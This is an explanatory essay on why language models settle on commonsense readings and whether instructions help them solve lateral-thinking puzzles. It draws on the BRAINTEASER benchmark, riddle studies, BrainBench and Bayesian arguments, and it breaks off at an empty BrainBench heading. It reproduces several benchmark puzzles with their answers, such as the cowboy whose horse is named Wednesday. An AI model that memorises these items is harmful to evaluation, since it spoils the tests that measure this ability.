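# Why language models default to commonsense readings, and whether instructions can make them reason against them

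## What a default reading is and what a lateral-thinking puzzle asks for

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to answer a question in its most usual sense. This fails when a puzzle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay two days and ride out on Wednesday. Counting the days doesn't help, because two days after Friday is Sunday. The standard solution is that Wednesday is the name of his horse.

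A model's default reading of a question is the interpretation it gives when nothing tells it how to read the question. This is usually what the person asking had in mind, so a model that keeps to it does well on most questions. The cowboy puzzle relies on the unstated assumption that "Wednesday" names a day. An unstated assumption that usually holds is a commonsense association, and a lateral-thinking puzzle is a question that looks impossible until the solver drops one. A conventional answer keeps the association, for example by suggesting that the cowboy spent both days in bed. That answer fails because the days still don't add up.

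Edward de Bono, a Maltese physician and psychologist, coined the term "lateral thinking", according to his *BMJ* obituary (Wallersteiner, 2021, *Edward de Bono*). Dudgeon's *Summary Biographies of Edward de Bono* traces its first use to a magazine interview in 1966, a year before de Bono's first book on the subject. De Bono meant much more by it than puzzles. In *How lateral thinking can help us find better ideas* (2009), he gave its purpose as cutting across patterns to find new ideas, and he thought it mattered most where there was no problem at all, in procedures that work well enough that nobody examines them. Research on language models has taken up only a narrow part of this, but it has kept one of his conditions, that a new idea must be logical in hindsight, which the horse meets and a merely strange answer does not.

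### Stated and implied premises

Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) needed a stricter definition to build *BRAINTEASER*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) made of such puzzles. They break a puzzle into premises, the statements a reader takes as given. The text of the cowboy puzzle gives three: he rides in on Friday, stays two days, and rides out on Wednesday. The reader adds two more without noticing, that Wednesday is the third day of the week and that Sunday comes two days after Friday. These five can't all be true. Careful step-by-step reasoning from them, which de Bono's followers call vertical thinking, can't solve the puzzle because the premises themselves conflict.

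One implied premise blocks the solution, in this case that Wednesday is a day of the week. The solver has to find an explanation that drops this premise and keeps the others. If Wednesday is the name of the cowboy's horse, he can arrive on Friday, stay two days and leave on Sunday. Jiang and colleagues wrote wrong options that change a different premise. In one, the cowboy stays in bed for two days, which changes the premise about his stay. In another, Friday and Saturday are holidays, which changes how the days are counted. Neither option solves the puzzle, because Wednesday is still a weekday in both.

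The paper also states the definition as a formula, which is slightly wrong. The formula requires that a solution contradict nothing in the premise set, but that set includes the blocking premise, so read literally it would rule out the answer that Wednesday is the horse's name. A sensible fix is to have the solver remove the blocking premise first and then respect the rest. The blocking premise could also be worded better. Wednesday is still the third day of the week even if the cowboy's horse has that name, so the solver should instead drop the assumption that "Wednesday" refers to the day in this question.

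A bigger complication is that a puzzle can have more than one solution. In *Friday*, the mathematician Khovanova (2026) describes giving her students a version in which the cowboy stays three days and leaves on Friday. Most answered that the horse was named Friday. One student proposed a town named Onfriday. Khovanova lists other answers: the cowboy drank so much that he lost four days to a blackout, or he left after three days, came back and left again on a Friday. In her favourite, the town celebrates fried food on a day it calls Friday, which fell on a Tuesday. These answers all remove the contradiction, but they drop different premises.

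So which premise counts as the blocking one depends partly on who wrote the answer key, and this affects scores. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected free answers to riddles from people and models. They had planned to accept only the standard solutions, but found that some other answers were also valid. Once they accepted those, the human participants' score on genuine riddles rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by making their test multiple-choice. They acknowledge that a model given the horse as one of four options only has to recognise the solution, and may pick it for a bad reason.

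### Stumpers

The idea of a blocking premise comes from psychology. In *Learning psychology from riddles*, Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick (2018) studied riddles they call stumpers, which describe a situation that seems impossible but has an obvious explanation. A stumper typically leaves people with no satisfying answer, whereas many trick questions tempt them into a wrong one.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues compare the reader to a film director with a short script. The script leaves most of the set open, so the director fills in the details, and most directors fill them in the same way. The researchers call this common scene the dominant construal, and it is the human counterpart of a default reading. A stumper is a riddle whose solution lies outside that scene. They tested four riddles on about a hundred people each, in two studies. The figures here come from the second.

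| Riddle | What most readers picture | What solves it | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant truthfully calls an attorney "my brother", and the attorney truthfully denies having brothers | A male accountant | The accountant is a woman | 48% |
| With street lights and headlights off and no moon, a truck driver sees a cow from far away | Night | It is daytime | 39% |
| A new passenger silently hands over five dollars, and the driver knows it is for a five-ride card and not a one-dollar ride | One five-dollar bill | Five one-dollar bills | 12% |
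| A large potato bag costs less than a single potato | A full bag | The bag is empty | 38% |

To check that these were the usual pictures, the researchers asked people who had worked on a different riddle to imagine the person or object without the riddle. Of those who imagined an accountant, 71% pictured a man. For five dollars, 88% pictured a single bill, and for a potato bag, 82% pictured a full one.

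The pictures don't simply follow what is most common in the world. Nearly 60% of American accountants were women in 2015, and one-dollar bills outnumber fives by more than five to one. The cow riddle is the most instructive of the four because a few words reverse the default. When people were asked to imagine a black asphalt road, 82% saw it by day, but 81% saw it by night when told that no streetlights were on. Bar-Hillel and colleagues explain this with a conversational norm described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers don't give more information than they need to, so one who mentions that the streetlights are off presumably means that it is dark. A default reading therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as on what the reader knows. These results come from people, so experiments on language models are needed to show whether they share these particular defaults.

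### Three tasks that get run together

People describe quite different tasks as "reasoning against common sense", and a prompt that suits one may be useless or harmful for another.

The cowboy puzzle requires a reinterpretation, in which the solver finds a second possible sense of a word or scene. Nothing in the solution is false or fantastical. The solver can then use common sense again to check it, since horses do have names and cowboys do ride horses out of town.

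Reasoning from a premise known to be false differs from solving a lateral-thinking puzzle because every word keeps its ordinary meaning. Given that all fish live in trees and that a salmon is a fish, the reasoner only has to accept the false premise for the sake of argument and conclude that a salmon lives in a tree. A model can fail by answering from its stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than what the prompt says. An instruction such as "treat the premises as true" gives the model all the information it needs. The equivalent instruction for the cowboy puzzle, "look for an unusual meaning", still leaves the model to work out which word to reinterpret.

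In another example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a hundred metres away. Should they walk or drive? The short distance is the prominent detail, and for most errands it is a good reason to walk. But the car has to be at the car wash, which the question leaves unstated because everybody knows it. A model that recommends walking has followed the usual pattern for questions about short trips. It needs to apply more common sense to the purpose of the trip, so telling it to ignore common sense would push it in the wrong direction.

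This is why "default reading" and "commonsense reading" have to stay separate. In the cowboy puzzle they are the same, and the solver must reject that shared reading. In the car-wash question they differ. They can also differ in the cowboy puzzle if the riddle appeared so often in a model's training data that the horse became its default reading. Such a model may bring up the horse even when the cowboy leaves on a day that fits the calendar.

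### What a prompt can contain

A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. In many products, the developer writes part of it, called the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation and which the user usually doesn't see. A request to read questions in an unusual way can appear in the system prompt or in the user's message.

Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains some. A zero-shot prompt can still include instructions that help the model. Jiang and colleagues tested ChatGPT zero-shot, but they added a line saying that the question was a brain teaser and needed creative thinking, to make the comparison with people fair. The other models got the standard templates from their own training. ChatGPT's score therefore can't show what it would have done by default. Fascendini and colleagues came closer to testing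 the default, because they asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation and said nothing about strategy.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, sometimes because the prompt asks it to think step by step. Many newer models are also trained to reason at length before replying, and do so when a setting called reasoning mode is on. A model that can check its first idea may abandon it, so it matters which setting a study used. Fascendini and colleagues collected all the models' answers with reasoning mode off, so their results don't establish how the same models behave with it on.

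For the question of whether instructions work, the most important difference is between an instruction, an example and a hint:

- An instruction tells the model how to read or reason: "Look for an unconventional meaning."
- An example shows it another puzzle with the solution. One of the puzzles in BRAINTEASER has a pilot who leaves Los Angeles on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands in Tokyo on Tuesday, in an aeroplane whose name is Tuesday.
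- A hint gives away part of the answer: "Wednesday may not be a day."

A model that solves the cowboy puzzle after the hint has shown very little, because the hint gives away the hard part. The pilot example gives away nearly as much, since it uses the same trick, and a model could copy that trick without any general ability to question its assumptions.

A study of children shows how much this overlap can matter. In *Stumped! Learning to think outside the box in 3-7-year old children*, Chu, O'Keeffe and colleagues gave 172 children nine stumpers in three sets of three, and played them the solution after each attempt. The stumpers in a set had related solutions; in one set, the answer was always that it was daytime. Success rose from 10.5% on the first stumper of a set to 25.5% on the third. Success on the first stumper of each new set, where the previous solutions no longer fit, is a better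 test of general skill, and it rose less, from 7.6% in the first set to 14.4% in the last. Every child heard the solutions, so some of that gain may come from practice alone.

Instructions alone do not always help people either. In the nine-dot problem, people must join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. The solution requires drawing lines that extend outside the square. Psychologists found that telling people they could leave the square helped only together with hints that gave away part of the solution.

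### Why a trick question needs a plain twin

If a prompt raises a model's score on lateral-thinking puzzles, the model may have become better at detecting when the usual reading fails, or it may have started giving unusual answers to everything. These two changes look the same on a test made only of trick questions.

A paired test separates them by posing each question in two versions, only one of which calls for the unusual consideration. Fascendini and colleagues built theirs from riddles. In one version, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the other, he leaves on Monday, and the right answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. A solver who brings up a horse in the second version is not paying attention to the question.

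Take an invented test with five such pairs, so ten questions, and compare what a model might do under different conditions.

| Condition | Trick versions right | Plain versions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| "Look for an unusual meaning", and the model does so everywhere | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| The same instruction, and the model does so mostly where the plain reading fails | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

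In the second row, the model gives the unusual answer to both versions of every pair, so it distinguishes none of them, whereas with no instruction it distinguished one. The score on the trick versions alone doesn't show this loss. It rises from 20% to 100%, which makes the second row look better than the third. Selectivity is how much a model's choice changes between the two versions, and over-application is giving the unusual answer where the plain one is right. The second row has no selectivity and complete over-application.

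The total understates this because half the questions in the invented test are tricks, while very few real questions are. If only five in a hundred questions were tricks, then at the same rates the model with no instruction would get 96 right and the model that always gives the unusual answer would get five.

All nine items in the children's study were stumpers, so a child who had learned to reject the first picture that came to mind every time could have improved just as much as one who had learned when to reject it. Fascendini and colleagues cite the study as evidence that children learned to distinguish stumpers from straightforward questions, but it included no straightforward questions.

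## Explanations of why models settle on the conventional reading

Getting a model to find an unusual reading, such as "Wednesday" being the name of a horse, requires knowing why the model misses it, because different causes call for different instructions. There are four main explanations. The model may favor the usual reading because it is common in the training data. It may recall a stored answer because the question looks familiar. It may interpret the question as a helpful listener would, assuming that people mean the usual thing. Or it may have the knowledge it needs but fail to use it because a prominent detail interferes. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they sometimes predict different answers to the same question, so experiments can tell them apart.

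### Common readings in the training data

Language models first learn by predicting the next word, a process called autoregression, in a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023; a version was published in *PNAS* in 2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that this early training still influences a model on tasks unrelated to predicting text.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which here says:

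P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The probability of an answer given the question is proportional to how well the answer fits the question multiplied by how common the answer is in general. If several answers fit equally well, the most common one is the most probable. If only one fits, how common it is shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so other answers keep some probability, and how common each one is helps to decide between them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate these two quantities, only that their behaviour should look roughly as if they did.

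"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text. It used eleven tasks, most of which have a fixed procedure and one right answer. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

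Both models also did worse on rarer tasks. Shifting letters two places is no harder than shifting them 13, but it is about 60 times rarer online, and both models did much worse at it. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded a message about something that hadn't been exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

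In all of these tests the prompt stated the rule, and the models still drifted towards common text. So if frequency is the cause, a clear instruction can fail, though it need not. McCoy and colleagues say that rare cases are harder for models, not impossible, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. They count this sensitivity to prompts as support for their view, since a system trained on sequences of words should react strongly to the words it gets.

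A cipher may be a poor stand-in for a lateral-thinking puzzle, because the cipher task is clear and the model makes mistakes in carrying it out, whereas in the cowboy puzzle the model has to work out what the question means. The sentence it needs there ("Wednesday is his horse") also isn't strange. The results on rare tasks partly answer this objection. Choosing a reading is a bit like choosing which task to do, and counting days is a much more common task than finding another sense for the name of a day. But this extends the theory, and the cipher experiments don't test the extension.

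The 2023 paper also left out the training that comes after next-word prediction, and that training has since become more important. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before replying. It did far better than the older models, and on the original tests it scored about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. But o1 still did much better when the answer was more probable, decoding 92% of the messages in the most likely group and 47% in the least likely.

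A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. The gap could also appear in how much hidden reasoning o1 used. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning for the second letters.

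McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could survive reasoning. The model writes its chain of thought by the same process that favours likely text, and it may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions are. The second would matter a lot for puzzles, since a model could come up with the horse and then reject the idea as far-fetched. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so o1's percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Reasoning mode should weaken the default but may not remove it.

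### How far an instruction can move a strong default

Bayes' rule also illustrates how strong an instruction has to be. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 questions worded like the one in the prompt have the usual meaning and five have an unusual one. The prior odds (those before any further evidence) are then 95 to 5 in favour of the usual reading.

Now the user adds "Look for an unconventional meaning." Suppose people add this sentence ten times as often when the unusual reading is right as when the usual one is. That ten is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the unusual side of the odds:

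95 : (5 × 10) = 95 : 50

The unusual reading now has a probability of 50/145, or about 34%, up from 5%, but the usual reading is still more likely at 66%. A model that always answers according to the likelier reading would answer as it did before, while one that picked readings in proportion to their probability would give the unusual answer about one time in three. Two researchers testing the same instruction could therefore disagree about whether it works if one looked at the single most likely answer and the other at many sampled answers. To make the two readings equally likely, the instruction would need a ratio of 19.

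So far the question itself has contributed nothing, which is unrealistic, because in the cowboy puzzle the days don't add up. Suppose a model that notices this treats it as evidence with a ratio of 4 for the unusual reading. In the plain version, where the days do add up, the same ratio counts against it. The probability of the unusual reading then looks like this:

| What the model takes from the question | No instruction | Instruction with a ratio of 10 | Instruction with a ratio of 100 |
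|---|---|---|---|
| The days don't add up (trick version) | 17% | 68% | 95% |
| The days add up (plain version) | 1% | 12% | 57% |
| Nothing, because it ignores the days | 5% | 34% | 84% |

The instruction in the middle column works as intended, making the unusual reading the likelier one in the trick version while leaving it unlikely in the plain version. With the stronger instruction, the model starts to adopt the horse reading in both. If a model ignores the days, no instruction can make it more selective, however strong, because the instruction shifts its reading of both versions equally. A prompt can lower the amount of evidence a model needs before it drops the usual reading, but the evidence has to come from the question.

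The example treats an instruction as a clue about what a text means, but developers also train models to obey instructions. A model might comply with "look for an unconventional meaning" however unlikely the resulting reading. In that case the effective ratio could be enormous, and the main risk would be that the model applies unconventional readings where they don't fit.

### A stored answer to a familiar question

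The cowboy riddle is old and widely copied, so a model's training data probably contains it many times with the answer attached. On this explanation, the model recalls the whole answer when a question looks like the riddle, and hardly interprets the question. This claim is narrower than the one about frequency. Bayesian weighing can take every detail of the question into account, but a model that recalls a stored answer may ignore a changed detail, such as the day of departure.

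The best argument for memorisation as the explanation comes from riddles. Fascendini and colleagues found that the more fully a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right, but also the more likely it was to get an altered version wrong. If the model had been reading the riddles better, it would have improved on both. They compare this with a study by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who showed image-processing models pictures that resembled famous optical illusions but contained none. When lines of plainly different lengths were arranged like a well-known illusion in which equal lines look unequal, the models still reported an illusion.

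The exact trigger for the retrieval is unknown, as Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge. It could be the cowboy, the closing "How is this possible?" or the general rhythm of a riddle. This matters for prompting because phrases like "look for an unusual meaning" also often accompany riddles. If such an instruction makes a question seem more like a riddle, it should help with famous riddles, do harm on altered ones, and make little difference on new puzzles that have no stored answer. In that case, rewriting the question so that it no longer sounds like a riddle might work better than any instruction about how to read it.

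Pure lookup doesn't easily explain why models sometimes switch to the plain answer when someone alters a riddle. A supporter can reply that the stored answer is only a strong candidate, which competes with a fresh reading of the question and sometimes loses. That is plausible, but it gives up much of what made the explanation distinctive, because a stored answer that competes with other candidates behaves much like a high prior probability. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need riddles of the same type that differ in how often each one appears online. The lookup explanation predicts that an individual riddle's fame affects the model's answer, beyond the effect of how common its type is.

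### Reading as a helpful listener would

Someone who asks for the nearest bank almost never means a riverbank, so a listener who assumes the usual meaning is being cooperative. On this view, a model's tendency to default to the usual reading is mostly a good habit, which fails on puzzles because puzzle writers deliberately exploit it.

Developers encourage the conventional reading when they train models, after next-word prediction, to give helpful responses. Some publish the standards they aim for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's standards, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when it needs to.

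OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised it around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says that models must understand human intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. But the new Spec warns against going too far in either direction, in a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The passage says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

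As Mowshowitz summarises the practical advice, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, cover several readings of an ambiguous question where possible, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also use what it knows about the user from earlier conversations, but not let that override the details of the request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update in August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

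In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour might not always match it.

Both companies' rules favour the reading the user intends, which isn't always the commonsense one. Someone who poses the horse riddle, for example, intends the day to be the horse's name. So if models give conventional answers mainly because they read cooperatively, instructions should work well. When a user says "This is a brain teaser", a model trained to follow the user's intent should change its reading at once. It should also do so selectively, because a cooperative reader who expects some trick questions still has no reason to assume a day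 is a horse's name when the days add up.

The car-wash question counts against this explanation. A helpful listener would realise that the person wants a clean car and would tell them to drive, so a model that recommends walking has failed at the kind of reading its developers say they want. One can plausibly reply that the training makes a model try to serve the user's purpose but doesn't guarantee that it works out what that purpose is. Something else then has to explain the failure. Published rules also show what a company is aiming for, not what its training achieved. Showing that this training strengthens the default would require comparing the same model before and after it.

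### Knowledge that goes unused

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) attributes the failure on such questions to activation, meaning that models know a car has to be present to be washed but don't use that knowledge. The benchmark has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a tempting but wrong line of thought. In one question, the user's internet connection has failed, and the choice is between googling how to fix it and phoning the provider. Current models almost certainly know that googling requires an internet connection. Tang suggests that they associate the word "troubleshooting" with searching online, and that this association overrides what they know.

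The word "suppression" fits this account if it means only that a cue keeps available knowledge from affecting the answer. The strongest argument for the account is a check that anyone can do. If a model answers yes when asked whether a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but then recommends walking there when asked about a hundred-metre trip, ignorance can't be the reason.

Tang didn't run that check, so the account is an interpretation of the scores. One hint in its favour is that models often got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 74.3% of the time but was right on every attempt for only 58% of the questions. It may well have had the knowledge throughout for the questions it got right only some of the time, although some of those right answers could be lucky guesses between two options. The paper gives inconsistent figures for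 the number of attempts. It reports ten per question but also 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which makes three, and the percentages fit three.

If models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it, a useful instruction would direct them to it without adding facts, such as "Before answering, list what has to be true for the plan to work." "Ignore common sense" should fail or do harm, since the neglected knowledge is common sense. Extra reasoning might help by giving the model more chances to recall the requirement, but in BrainBench it raised scores by only about three percentage points for each of the two models that Tang tested with and without it. Scores fell in some categories, but with only five questions in each, those drops could easily be noise.

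A sceptic could say that the check proves less than it seems to, because asking directly whether the car must be there is a different prompt that makes the right answer very likely. A correct answer shows that the model can produce the fact in that setting, but not that the fact was present and suppressed in the other. If the fact never came up there, the frequency explanation is enough, because short distances usually go with walking.

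Researchers can test whether a cue causes a mistake by changing the cue without changing the facts that determine the answer. If a model recommends driving when the question doesn't mention the distance, but wrongly recommends walking when it does, then the distance is causing the mistake. To learn whether the cue overrode the model's relevant knowledge or that knowledge never came up, researchers also have to look at the model's internal activity while it answers.

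### Where the explanations part ways

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the explanations concern different questions. Frequency is about what the training data rewards, retrieval and suppression are about how a model processes a particular prompt, and cooperative reading is about why the default is useful and why developers might strengthen it. A model could give a conventional answer because a common association, learned from its data and reinforced by later training, outweighed a fact the model also had. Frequency, suppression and cooperative reading would then all help explain the answer, but retrieval of a stored answer would not.

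These explanations still predict different answers to particular questions. The table also includes a simpler idea that often underlies discussion of models and common sense, that models have a general tendency towards the sensible, everyday answer.

| Explanation | Famous riddle | Altered riddle | New lateral-thinking puzzle | Instruction most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Trick answer | Trick answer, if that riddle pattern is more common than the plain question | Conventional answer | A strong, specific one |
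| Stored answer | Trick answer | Trick answer | No stored answer to give, unless the puzzle resembles a known one | One that makes the question look less familiar |
| Cooperative reading | Trick answer, since the user is plainly posing a riddle | Plain answer | Unusual answer, if the model recognises a puzzle and can solve it | One that says what the user wants |
| Suppression | Depends on which cue is prominent | Trick answer, if the riddle's form hides the plain fact | Conventional answer | One that points to the neglected fact |
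| General pull towards common sense | Conventional answer | Plain answer | Conventional answer | One that tells the model to drop everyday assumptions |

The altered riddle is the most informative column. If models simply favored commonsense answers too strongly, it would be the easiest question, because the commonsense answer is correct. The frequency and stored-answer explanations both predict that models will give a trick answer to anything that resembles a riddle. A model that fails only the famous riddle has a very different problem from one that fails only the altered version, although an instruction to think unconventionally might seem to suit both.

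The prediction for cooperative reading in that column is less certain than the table suggests. People rarely ask how something is possible when it obviously is, so a listener asked to explain how the cowboy managed to leave on Monday might reasonably suspect that the speaker has misstated a riddle, and answer the intended one. Ideally the listener would mention this suspicion, but Fascendini and colleagues asked for short answers, which left little room to do so. However, most people who saw their altered riddles took them at face value. An easy way to test whether a model is correcting a suspected mistake would be to tell it that the wording is exactly as intended.

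The frequency explanation has a different weakness: it can be made to fit almost any result. If a model says that the cowboy stayed in bed, the answer can be attributed to how common ordinary talk about days of the week is, and if it says that the horse is called Wednesday, to how common the riddle is. Both are common, so the explanation predicts nothing until someone specifies what to count and counts it before running the test. McCoy and colleagues did this for their ciphers. It is much harder to do for readings of a question, because a word count doesn't show which sense the writer meant.

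### Whether a rational default can be an error

If 95 in 100 questions have the usual meaning, a reader who always assumes it is right 95% of the time, so it seems odd to call the habit a mistake. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this defence for altered riddles, that giving an inventive answer is statistically rational because nearly everything shaped like a riddle needs one. They reply that it makes no difference whether we call this rational or a mistake, because either way the models aren't checking whether the content of the question calls for one. This slightly overstates their results, since the models answered about half of the altered riddles correctly.

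A better reply is that the defence accounts only for the prior in Bayes' rule, while a rational reader also uses the evidence in the question. In the altered riddle that evidence is decisive, because the days add up and leave nothing to explain. Keeping the trick answer isn't rational inference, however well the prior matches the training data. Nor is giving a conventional answer to the original puzzle, where the days don't add up, or to the car-wash question, where the decisive evidence is common knowledge.

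When a model can't make full use of the evidence, whether defaulting to a sensible reading is an error depends on whether one judges the answer or the method. Someone who can only half decode a message does well to guess a sensible English sentence, and by that standard GPT-4's apocalypse answer was a reasonable guess. But the question had one right answer, and GPT-4 gave a wrong one without indicating that it was a guess. A user who relies on the answer mostly cares whether it is correct.

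Other requests leave both readings open. Careful reading can't settle whether a user who writes "Clean up my desktop" wants tidy folders or an empty screen, so a default can be justified and still turn out wrong. Potential harm matters as well as probability, because mistakenly deleting files does far more harm than tidying them or asking. A model should sometimes act on the less likely reading, or on neither, if acting on the likelier one could do serious damage.

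A user can also change which default is rational by saying how common trick questions are. If a user truthfully says "Half of these questions contain a trick", a good reader should start from even odds instead of 95 to 5. In the earlier example, this has the same effect as an instruction with a ratio of 19, and a model that detects whether the days add up would give the right reading a probability of 80% in both versions. "Ignore common sense" doesn't indicate how many tricks to expect. If a user adds it to an ordinary set of questions, where tricks are rare, a model that treats it as a sign of many tricks will do worse than it would without the instruction.

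## Puzzle benchmarks: how often models choose the conventional answer

In 2023, ChatGPT got more than a third of a new set of lateral-thinking puzzles wrong, and several other models did no better than guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, and the best now score higher than ordinary people on some trick questions. These scores are the most direct evidence of how often models miss an unusual reading, though working out what each test measured takes some care.

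### The BRAINTEASER puzzles

Jiang and colleagues collected more than ten thousand puzzles from public websites to make BRAINTEASER. After they removed duplicates and puzzles that didn't fit their definition, 373 remained. Sentence puzzles like the one about the cowboy, in which the solver has to see the situation differently, make up 209 of them. The other 164 are word puzzles, which depend on spelling. For example, the answer to "What part of London is in France?" is the letter N.

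Every question has four options. For the sentence puzzles, a program that generates everyday inferences drafted the wrong options, and annotators revised them. They all keep the blocking premise, so they are conventional answers. For the word puzzles, the wrong options are similar words, such as mozzarella in a puzzle about a cheese that is made backwards (edam). The fourth option is always "None of the above", which represents giving up on the puzzle but is the right answer to 6% of the questions.

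To catch memorised answers, the researchers wrote two more versions of each puzzle, bringing the total to 1,119 questions. One version rewords the question and keeps the same answer. The other moves the trick to a new setting, as when the cowboy becomes a pilot whose aeroplane is named Tuesday. GPT-4 drafted the new settings and people corrected them.

| | Sentence puzzles | Word puzzles | All three versions right (sentence) | All three versions right (word) |
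|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24.4% | 25.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| FlanT5, largest version | 34.0% | 39.8% | 11.0% | 20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 43.4% | 20.7% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| ChatGPT | 62.7% | 53.5% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| People | 92.0% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 89.6% |

The figures for people come from three annotators who answered a sample of 102 questions. ChatGPT's prompt described each question as a brain teaser, so the model might have scored lower without that description.

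The drop from 62.7% to 39.7% seems mostly to reflect inconsistency, with ChatGPT solving a puzzle in one form and missing it in another. Memorisation that fails once the wording changes doesn't fit the details very well. ChatGPT solved 127 of the 209 original sentence puzzles. When the puzzles were reworded, it missed 21 of those but solved 18 that it had missed before. When they were moved to new settings, it solved 142. A model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on both versions than on the originals.

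Memorisation may still have played a part, because the new settings were often easier. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a man who shaves every day but keeps a long beard, because he is a barber who shaves other people. In the new version, a man goes to a football team every day but never plays, because he is the coach. That answer is much more obvious, so a model that had memorised the barber answer could do just as well on the new puzzle without a remembered answer. The word puzzle results are somewhat more consistent with memorisation, since ChatGPT solved 92 of the original puzzles and 85 of those in new settings.

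### What training on common sense did

The paper's most direct evidence on defaults comes from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues compared it with two versions that other researchers had trained further on questions about everyday knowledge. Plain RoBERTa got 43.4% of the sentence puzzles right. The first version got 39.1%, and the second, trained with a method called CAR, got 10.9%, less than half the score expected from guessing.

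The first drop is small, but it came where one would expect, with the model losing eight points on the original puzzles and only about one on the new settings, where the misleading associations are weaker. CAR's score of 10.9% is harder to dismiss, because a model that had only become worse at puzzles would have scored near 24%. Scoring so far below that requires a consistent preference for wrong options. One would expect this preference if the extra training taught the model to favour whatever usually goes with the situation, since the right answer to a sentence puzzle is usually something else.

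CAR may simply have picked "None of the above" too often. A model that always picked it would get about 6%, and the paper doesn't report which wrong options CAR chose. The word puzzles are some evidence against this explanation. Their answers depend on letters, so everyday knowledge about situations shouldn't interfere, and the two trained versions scored 22.0% and 29.9% on them, up from 20.7%. The training therefore didn't make the model worse at every puzzle with this format.

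By contrast, when Jiang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a separate collection of riddles, its score on sentence puzzles rose to 47.5%. They warn that some puzzles may be in both the riddle collection and the benchmark.

Having more common sense doesn't necessarily make a model worse at lateral thinking. The largest FlanT5 model presumably had more everyday knowledge than the smallest, and it scored higher (34% versus 19%). The harm came from extra training that rewarded a small model for picking the usual association. A more capable model can learn that association and still choose another answer when it doesn't fit.

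### Two mistakes, and why examples didn't fix them

In one puzzle, a man calls his dog from the other side of a river and the dog crosses without getting wet, because the river is frozen. ChatGPT and FlanT5 answered both this puzzle and a reworded version correctly. They then failed on a puzzle about a man who has to cross a river and can neither swim nor use a bridge. The correct option was again that the river was frozen, but Jiang and colleagues report the chosen answer as the man jumping half a mile. They attribute the failure to memorisation.

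They attribute the other mistake to a commonsense association. In that puzzle, a driver with a broken headlight sees a black dog on an unlit road. The driver can see the dog because it is daytime, the same trick as in the stumper about the truck driver and the cow. The model chose the answer that the driver is good at listening.

Neither of these wrong answers is sensible, since nobody can jump half a mile and hearing a dog isn't seeing it. They are conventional only in that they keep the assumption that blocks the solution, which is that the river is liquid in one puzzle and that it is night in the other. A low score on BRAINTEASER therefore shows that a model failed to drop an assumption, but it is weak evidence that the model prefers realistic answers. An instruction to be less realistic might not help a model that already gives unrealistic answers.

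Worked examples made little difference on the sentence puzzles. ChatGPT scored 62.7% with none, 63.8% with two, 59.2% with four, 62.2% with six and 64.4% with eight. The dip at four is bigger than the overall gain, so there is no clear trend. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the puzzles differ too much for a model to learn a general pattern from a few examples. On word puzzles, eight examples raised the score from 53.5% to 56.5%, possibly because they drew attention to spelling, which helps with nearly all of these puzzles.

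### BrainBench

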